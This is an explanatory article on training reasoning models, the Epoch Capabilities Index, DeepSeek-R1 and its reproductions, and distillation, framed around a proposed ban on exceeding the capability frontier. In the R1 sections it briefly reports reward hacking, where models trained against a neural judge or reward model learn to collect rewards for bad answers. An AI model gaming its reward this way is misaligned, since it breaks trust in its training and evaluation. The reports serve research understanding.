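# Can small teams only copy frontier AI, or also advance it? Replication, distillation and a ban on exceeding the frontier

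## Training recipes, the capability frontier and a ban on exceeding it

Large language models learn from very large quantities of text to write, program, reason and answer questions. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones using very large numbers of specialised AI chips. Other groups, from Chinese companies to university laboratories, have repeatedly come close to the leaders' results some months later with far less hardware. Whether these groups can also get ahead matters for one proposal to slow AI down, which would ban making systems more capable than any that exist but leave all other AI work legal.

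### How developers make a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train these models in stages. A training recipe describes the steps in order, the data, the settings and the reward rules in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

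A training recipe has to specify which web pages, books and computer code to collect, how to filter out duplicates and junk, and how much of each kind of data to keep. Developers also increasingly add synthetic text, which other models wrote. These choices about data may account for a large part of the field's progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, guesses that the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training) needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, a tenfold yearly fall would compound to a factor of about a million, and Ho does not think the two designs differ enough to explain that. Following the researcher Beren Millidge, he credits much of the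 gain to better data, though he is not sure the numbers add up.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or word fragment) in the collected text. This produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. The recipe for this stage must specify the architecture (the layout of the network), the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the number of tokens, and the schedule on which training changes the parameters. Published rules for these choices go out of date, so a team that follows an old rule may not be copying current practice. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study proposed an optimal ratio of data to parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, developers of recent models have used about twenty times more data per parameter than that.

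Developers next fine-tune the base model by training it to produce good answers to example prompts. For a reasoning model, the example answers include whole reasoning traces. The recipe must specify who or what wrote the examples, how many there are, how the developers chose them, and how long to train. Billions of tokens can be enough for fine-tuning, compared with trillions for pretraining.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem many times, and an algorithm makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. A recipe for this stage must include the problems or environments (for example, a software project with automatic tests, in which the model can act) and the exact reward rule, such as one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. It must also include the update algorithm, the number of attempts per problem and when to stop. Good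 environments are expensive. Ho puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data, including environments, in the billions of dollars.

A finished training recipe does not show how much compute went into finding it. Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than the final training run. He finds the same at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with much smaller budgets. A follower with the complete recipe can skip most of those experiments, but one with only half of it has to work out the rest.

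### What a leader lets out

Leaders release their advantage in four forms: the written recipe, the weights, the model's outputs, and the bare fact that something works.

A team with a written training recipe can skip the experiments behind it but still has to do the training run. Leading developers seldom publish a complete recipe, though parts spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change employers. Ho points out that ideas also flow to the large companies, which read the academic literature and hire from academia.

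Weights are a model's trained parameters. When a developer publishes them (an open-weight release), anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. A follower gets a pretrained model without paying for the pretraining and can go straight to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The weights don't include a description of the training data, so a team can extend the model without being able to rebuild it.

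Anyone who buys access to a strong model can collect its answers and train a weaker model on them, which developers call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

Of the four, the bare fact that something can be done is the easiest to pass on. Ho writes of "four minute mile" effects, after the running record that many athletes broke once one had shown it was possible. When a company demonstrates a breakthrough, others learn that the effort is worthwhile and work hard to repeat it. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1. *Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a recurring cycle in which one company jumps ahead, rivals work out what it did, and the gap closes. Its evidence concerns companies with substantial budgets, so it doesn't show how much the bare fact helps a group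 of a few dozen people.

A leader controls these four to different degrees. It can withhold the recipe and the weights at little cost. It can also ration outputs by hiding reasoning traces or reserving its best model for chosen customers, but doing so loses it sales. It can't keep the fact secret once it shows the product to anyone.

None of the four exists before the leader has reached the result. According to Ho, a company with little compute can compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. He argues that only invention offers a chance of overtaking the leaders, though catching up makes it easier to overtake them later.

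### Three meanings of "frontier"

People use "frontier" to mean three different things. The capability frontier is the highest level of general ability that any existing model has reached. The efficiency frontier is the least training compute with which anyone can reach a given level. The frontier of method is the newest technique that works, regardless of who has it or how small a model it was demonstrated on.

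A team can lead in efficiency or methods while trailing in capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in August 2025, does much better than the company's 2020 GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although the two took about the same training compute. This was a large gain in efficiency, but it did not advance the capability frontier, which OpenAI moved two days later with the far larger GPT-5. Conversely, Ho suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, are inefficient for their size, yet Grok 4 came out close to the top in capability. DeepSeek devised GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and MLA, a more efficient attention mechanism, while its models trailed the American leaders in general ability.

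Training recipes, the capability frontier and a ban on exceeding it are connected through what researchers call effective compute, the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods and data. A team that matches today's best model with a tenth of the compute has not built anything more capable. But a company with the leaders' chips could apply the same saving to a full-sized run and get the equivalent of ten times the compute, provided the method still works at that size. Some methods save even more in larger runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

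### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tracking who leads on capability, and by how much, requires a lasting measure. Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's own overview, into one score per model.

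The calculation gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and fits all of these to the recorded results with one formula:

expected score of *m* on *b* = σ(*α*<sub>b</sub> × (*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how quickly the expected score rises beyond that point. Not every model has to take every test, because two benchmarks can be compared through the models that took both. The results below, from Epoch AI's data, cover three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of a hard competition) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level).

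| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (Feb 2023) | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| LLaMA-65B (Feb 2023) | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5, medium setting (Aug 2025) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 solved nearly all of the school problems but almost none of the competition problems, and these two scores help place the competition test far above the school test on the scale.

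Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, so only differences between scores are meaningful. On this scale gpt-oss-20b scores about 137, thirteen points below GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training, so a seven-point deficit is roughly half a year of progress at the average pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which researchers from Epoch and Google DeepMind set out the method, finds that capability rises in a straight line over time even though the calculation uses no dates, which offers some reassurance that the scale tracks something real.

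The index is less precise than its decimals suggest. In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, overlapped almost all of that range. Three points in either direction is more than two months of frontier progress, and a law that used the index to decide whether a model was "more capable than any existing model" would have the same margin of error.

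Epoch AI also warns that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do so more aggressively, which would make them look closer to the leaders than they are. A model that excels in one field and does little else may get a low score, so the index may understate the progress of small teams, which often work on one skill at a time. A single score also hides how a model's abilities differ from one another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The post replaces the single score with four.

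Rankings on the ECI appear to hold up under a different index in at least one case. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which models academic papers evaluate, repeated its analysis with a rival index from Artificial Analysis, available for 55% of its papers, and the direction of its first two results held. According to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, OpenAI has since suggested a different measure for pacing AI development, the perplexity of a company's pretrained models, meaning how poorly they predict unseen text. That would capture the first training stage but miss whatever reinforcement learning adds.

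### Small teams and compute-poor companies

By convention, a small team has at most a few dozen people and at most about a thousand AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak. A thousand H100s doing useful work 40% of the time would complete 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the best-known follower of o1, took that much compute. Its admittedly speculative estimate for o1 is ten times higher, which would occupy the same chips for more than three years. Neither estimate includes the compute used for experiments.

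DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are compute-poor companies, with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, though they are often cited in arguments about what small teams can do. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But if a leader has hundreds of thousands of chips, a tenth of that is still tens of thousands, and these companies employ hundreds of people. They pretrain their own large models and pay for their own experiments.

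Their results therefore set an upper bound on what a small team can do. If a company with tens of thousands of chips cannot take the lead in general capability, a group with one thousand is unlikely to, but the company's success would not show that the group could succeed too. The bound holds firmly for the capability frontier, where compute matters most, but only loosely for new methods, since a handful of people can come up with a good idea.

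### Two positions

One view is that small teams can only follow. They depend on a leader for a recipe, weights, outputs or at least a demonstration, and would stall without one. The record on general capability supports this view. In Epoch AI's table, every model that set a new high on the ECI between March 2023 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Ho adds that the companies with the most compute also produced many of the most notable inventions, including reasoning models and scaling laws, which relate compute to performance.

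The other position is that small teams can also lead, because scarcity forces them to look for savings and they lose less when a risky idea fails, whereas a company with an enormous training run has reason to stay with what it knows. Ho accepts the point about risk but doubts that it outweighs the leaders' advantage in experiments and talent. He is judging whether compute-poor companies can overtake the leaders on capability, so his doubt doesn't rule out a small team leading on method or efficiency.

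Whether a ban only on exceeding the frontier would work depends on whether small teams can advance AI or only copy it. If they can only copy, stopping the few leading developers would let everyone else catch up to the present frontier but not pass it, because there would be nothing more capable to copy. If small teams can advance AI, the ban must also reach them, and they are far harder to find. Even a team that never builds a more capable model could publish a method that lets someone else build one with less compute than the authorities are watching for.

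## Reproducing reasoning training after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. The company published the model's weights and a paper describing much of the training recipe. Many groups tried to repeat the work, usually with a tiny fraction of DeepSeek's hardware. Their attempts directly test how far a small team can get with a mostly public recipe.

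### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek built two reasoning models. It built one of them, R1-Zero, to test whether reinforcement learning alone could turn a base model into a reasoning model, with no worked examples to imitate. It started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple training loop. Each step used 32 questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science or logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, or 512 in all. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward for a correct result. It gave an equal reward if the model had separated its reasoning from its answer in the required format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek decided against using a neural network as the judge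 because a model trained for long enough against one tends to find its flaws and collect rewards for bad answers (reward hacking).

DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts also became much longer, and the model checked its own work more often. Scores jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens.

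Even so, R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did badly at writing and following instructions.

### The GRPO rule

To decide which attempts to make more likely, DeepSeek used its own method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores every attempt against the other attempts at the same question. The score is called the advantage:

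*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and gets one right, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The update makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model got three of the four right, each correct attempt would get only +0.58, so the update reinforces a correct attempt more strongly on a question the model usually fails.

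The full objective adds two brakes. With *ρ*<sub>i</sub> as the probability of attempt *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(*ρ*<sub>i</sub> × *A*<sub>i</sub>, clip(*ρ*<sub>i</sub>, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*<sub>i</sub>) − *β* × KL

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so raising a good attempt's probability past the upper limit in a single update does not improve the objective further. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the newest version every 400 steps. The penalty *β* was very light, at 0.001. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set *ε* to 10, an extremely loose limit. It found that a lower value cut off the training signal for many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

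Under the advantage formula, a model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail, because every reward equals the mean. This matters when copying the method, since a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

GRPO is more a convenience than a necessity. PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network of about the same size to predict rewards, which takes extra memory and compute. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with the usual default settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

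### The four stages of R1

To turn R1-Zero's ability into a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

1. **Cold-start fine-tuning.** R1-Zero wrote solutions to several thousand problems. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and readable reasoning, had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. **First reinforcement learning stage.** DeepSeek used the R1-Zero rewards plus one for the share of words in the correct language. This made the reasoning more readable at a slight cost in performance.
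3. **Second fine-tuning.** The model from the previous stage wrote many answers to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. That gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. **Second reinforcement learning stage.** This stage ran for 1,700 steps. For general requests, DeepSeek trained two further models to score helpfulness and safety. It used their scores only in the last 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

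DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. The tests included IF-Eval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences, and ArenaHard, which uses a model to judge answers to difficult user requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6% | 53.6% |
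| After cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3% | 92.3% |

The four stages greatly improved programming, instruction following and conversation, but barely improved competition mathematics. R1 scored below R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and on graduate-level science questions. A team that cares mainly about mathematics can therefore skip most of the pipeline, as most of the reproductions did.

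The later stages also relied on models DeepSeek already had. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to generate the first examples, V3 to rewrite them and judge some of the answers, and an earlier model, V2.5, to help write the tests for programming problems. A team without such models has to find substitutes.

### What DeepSeek published, and what it paid

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models distilled from R1, along with code for running them and a sample of its data. It did not release the training code, the questions it used for reinforcement learning, the 800,000 fine-tuning examples or the pretraining data. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that DeepSeek still shared more about the training than developers usually do.

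In September 2025, Nature published a version of the R1 paper with more details of the training. Its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives the settings for each stage, the size of each dataset, the cost and a list of failed experiments. The groups that began copying R1 in January had to work without most of this. Some details are still unclear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or about 333,000 questions in total. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies around 208,000 distinct questions, but the supplement lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning problems. Anyone trying to repeat R1-Zero exactly would have to guess at the reason for the difference.

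DeepSeek reports that the training took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero took 101,000, R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. DeepSeek used 512 chips at a time, and the two models together needed less than twelve days of computing. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $294,000, so a small team could afford to rent the hardware for these runs.

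The $294,000 excludes the training of V3-Base, which DeepSeek reported cost about $5.6 million, roughly nineteen times as much. At the same $2 an hour, that is 2.8 million chip-hours, or nearly four months of continuous use of a thousand chips. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and approaches that DeepSeek abandoned, including one that rewarded individual reasoning steps and one that borrowed the search method of the Go program AlphaGo. The paper names 18 core contributors and more than a hundred others, so this was not the work of a small team.

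### The reproductions

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, started the best-known project, Open R1, within days of the release. An early progress report, Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, names the two missing pieces it wanted to rebuild as the training pipeline and the synthetic data. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the project's public code repository, sets out a plan in three steps:

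1. Recreate DeepSeek's small distilled models by fine-tuning on reasoning traces written by R1.
2. Recreate the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which would probably require new large datasets.
3. Go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages, as DeepSeek had done with R1.

Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May 2025. It released 350,000 checked traces from R1 on mathematics, programming and science, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them. Nothing suggests that it finished the other two steps. In May 2026 the repository was still labelled a work in progress, and its latest news was still the completion of the first step.

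*OpenR1 Distill 7B* reports that Hugging Face's model largely matched its target, the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It scored 52.7% against 51.3% on AIME 2024 and was slightly ahead on science and programming, but it trailed by 89.0% to 93.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The final fine-tuning used eight chips. Generating the traces took more hardware, because R1 is so large that the team settled on 32 H100s to run it efficiently. Every trace came from R1, so the project relied on the finished product of DeepSeek's pipeline to reproduce part of that pipeline.

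In a project called SimpleRL, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that the Chinese company Alibaba had built for mathematics. They trained it on about 8,000 problems with known answers. They used PPO instead of GRPO, without fine-tuning examples or a reward model. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%, matching a rival method that had started from the same model and used far more data. Fine-tuning the base model on the same 8,000 problems lowered its average to 26.5%.

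The AIME score doubled, from 16.7% to 33.3%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the trained model solved ten instead of five. The gain on MATH-500, from 52.4% to 77.2%, is much better evidence of improvement. The team had arrived at a similar approach independently and ran many of the experiments before R1's release, so its work is only partly a replication.

TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on a number puzzle for less than $30, and the model began to check and revise its own attempts.

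Three more projects pushed the scores higher. DeepScaleR, from a Berkeley group, applied reinforcement learning to the smallest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Open-Reasoner-Zero, by the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, and DAPO, by ByteDance and Tsinghua, both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model. DeepSeek had also run its R1-Zero method on that model, so the results can be compared fairly.

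| Project | Starting model | Training data | Compute | AIME 2024 | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 traces from R1 | 8 chips for the final fine-tuning | 52.7% | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, but not R1-Zero or R1 |
| SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 8,000 maths problems | – | 33.3% | Longer reasoning and self-checking from reinforcement learning alone, at a lower level |
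| TinyZero | 3B base model | Number puzzles | Under $30 | – | Self-checking on one kind of puzzle |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B model distilled from R1 | About 40,000 maths problems | About 3,800 hours on A100 chips | 43.1% | Further gains by reinforcement learning, but from a model that R1 had already taught |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | Maths and reasoning problems | About a tenth of the steps in DeepSeek's 32B run | 48.1% | The R1-Zero method at 32B |
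| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | About 17,000 maths problems | About half the steps in DeepSeek's 32B run | 50% | The R1-Zero method at 32B |
| *DeepSeek's own 32B run* | Qwen2.5-32B | Maths, code and science | More than 10,000 steps | 47.0% | – |
| *R1-Zero* | V3-Base, 671B | Maths, code, science and logic | 101,000 H800 hours | 77.9% | – |

DAPO also suggests that DeepSeek's published recipe was not sufficient. When its developers ran plain GRPO, they reached only about 30% on AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47% from the same base model, and they complained that DeepSeek had concealed key details. They closed the gap with several changes of their own, including discarding questions on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since the model learns nothing from them. They then published the full system, including the data and code.

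### The method or the capability

Two outside groups equalled or slightly beat DeepSeek's own result at 32 billion parameters while using less training. Both reproduced the R1-Zero method, and DAPO improved on it. But the 32B models remained nearly thirty points behind R1-Zero on the same test. None of the projects in the table applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base, whose weights were free to download, or to any model near its size.

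DeepSeek's own comparison suggests why most groups didn't repeat its reinforcement learning. The 32B model that it trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME, while the same base model fine-tuned on R1's traces scored 72.6% and took much less compute. A team that wanted a good small model therefore had no practical reason to choose reinforcement learning over copying R1's outputs.

The reproductions were also narrow. Nearly all the scores above come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reviews these replication studies, lists extending reasoning beyond mathematics and programming as a direction for future work. R1 also writes, translates and answers open questions. DeepSeek trained it for these tasks with reward models in the two later stages, and Open R1 did not finish the corresponding part, its third step.

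People got R1's capability by downloading its weights, and they learned how the method worked from the reproductions. By mid-2025, anyone with a few chips and a suitable base model could train a small reasoning model.

### What the downloaded base model contributes

Every project in the table began with a model that a much larger company had pretrained, and there is good evidence that the results depend heavily on that model. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B model, neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The same approach worked on models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that the effect of reinforcement learning is "highly dependent on the underlying model capacity" and advised other researchers to start with large models.

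SimpleRL succeeded with a 7B model, so size is not the whole explanation. The difference may come from the base model's training data. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on large amounts of mathematics, so it could already solve half of MATH-500 before SimpleRL trained it further. V3-Base was also trained on plenty of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have indirectly passed on some of those models' knowledge.

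That admission raises the possibility that R1-Zero had only recovered reasoning patterns from other models' output on the web. In one control experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1 appeared. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Reasoning traces from o1 can't explain that gain, but ordinary answers by earlier models might, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

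Yue, Chen and colleagues started a wider argument in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which asked whether this kind of training adds any ability at all. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will nearly always fail on a single attempt, but has a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 128. On single attempts, the models trained by reinforcement learning clearly beat their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models better at picking solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of solutions they tried.

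Two replies disputed the claim. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a 1.5B model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles, and it solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's traces, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can extend a reasoning model, but not what it adds to a raw base model. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure. Answers on AIME are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with enough attempts can reach the right one by faulty reasoning. When they counted only the attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models again outperformed the base models.

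In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model that SimpleRL used, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for genuine rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from drawing out habits the model had already learned. Random rewards didn't work on the Llama and OLMo models they tried, which suggests that the effect depends on how Alibaba had trained Qwen. SimpleRL's gain of 25 points on the same test may therefore owe less to its 8,000 problems than it appeared to in January 2025.

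Reinforcement learning made R1 a much more useful model in practice, which pass@k can obscure. A base model that finds the right answer once in several hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, and voting among the attempts doesn't solve the problem for a weak model. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, the score on AIME 2024 rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer.

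If Yue and colleagues are right, the company that pretrained a base model has largely fixed how far a small team that downloads it can go, and reinforcement learning only brings the team closer to that limit. If the Nvidia group is right, longer training on new kinds of problem could take the team past it. The evidence for new ability comes mainly from puzzles and from small models, which are easier to surpass than a frontier model. It is much better established that results depend on the starting model, and this fits the GRPO arithmetic, in which a question the model never solves contributes nothing to training.

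### Fully open reasoning models

INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, shows how far open developers got once they had absorbed the R1 method. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the 106-billion-parameter reasoning model on 512 Nvidia H200 chips for about two months and published its training software and environments. This was a far bigger effort than most of the R1 reproductions, though the number of chips was within a small team's means. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the compute-poor company Z.ai, instead of pretraining its own.

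The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, carried out every stage from pretraining to the reasoning model. It released its Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the pretraining data, the code, the intermediate versions and the recipe for each stage. For the 32B model, Ai2 used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is at the upper limit of a small team's hardware, though Ai2 has many more people than a small team. Ai2 presented the result as the strongest fully open reasoning model of its size, and compared it mainly with open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which are themselves well below the capability frontier.

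Larger developers have since released stronger models with much, but not all, of their training data. Nvidia's Nemotron models generally outperform Olmo. For Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia has published data covering an estimated 40 to 50% of the 25 trillion pretraining tokens. The missing portion includes the code data, which made up about 14% of the total.

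## Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Open R1 used this method to make its small model. How closely a student can copy its teacher depends partly on whether the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities or only its text.

### Copying probabilities and copying text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google introduced the name in 2015 for a way of shrinking image and speech recognition models. Their method also works for language models, which give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Training adjusts the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, the measure that GRPO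 uses as a brake:

KL = Σ *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) × ln(*p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>S</sub>(*x*))

The sum includes every token *x*, with *p*<sub>T</sub> as the teacher's probability and *p*<sub>S</sub> as the student's. In the example it is 0.53 − 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.37, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns from this one sentence that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. Hinton and his colleagues flattened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that small probabilities would count for more. With their "temperature" set to 2, the teacher's 90, 8 and 2% become 69, 21 and 10%.

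This form requires the teacher's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every position in the text. A team that has downloaded the teacher's weights can calculate them, but a closed model's customers can't, because the seller doesn't supply them. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at Ai2, makes this point in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects.

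The second form needs only text. The team sends the teacher a set of questions, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest with the ordinary next-word loss, −ln *p*<sub>S</sub>(the token the teacher wrote). If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the student learns nothing about the probabilities the teacher gave Sydney and Melbourne. Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. With unlimited text the two forms would therefore teach the same thing, but with a few thousand answers the second gives a much rougher estimate of the teacher's probabilities. "Distillation" now usually means this second form, although Lambert thinks "synthetic data" describes it better.

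A student that has only read good answers may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token. Developers usually reverse the KL divergence, weighting each term by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. In the example, the largest term then comes from the 40% that the student gives to Sydney. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, attributes the method's appeal to the teacher's feedback on every token, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is one number for a whole attempt. According to Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, so closed models can't be used as teachers here either.

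### Reasoning models for a few hundred dollars

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, tested how well open models could imitate ChatGPT by training on its outputs. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters at first judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. On targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better base models would help open developers more than further imitation.

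Reasoning traces gave student models more to imitate. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were mostly a conclusion with a short explanation. A trace runs to thousands of tokens and includes false starts and checks, so the student can learn a way of working that carries over to new problems. Base models had also improved, partly because developers had trained them on far more mathematics. In early 2025, several groups found that a strong base model could learn from surprisingly few traces.

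| Project | Starting model | Teacher | Examples | Cost of fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | Under $450 | 43% on AIME 2024 |
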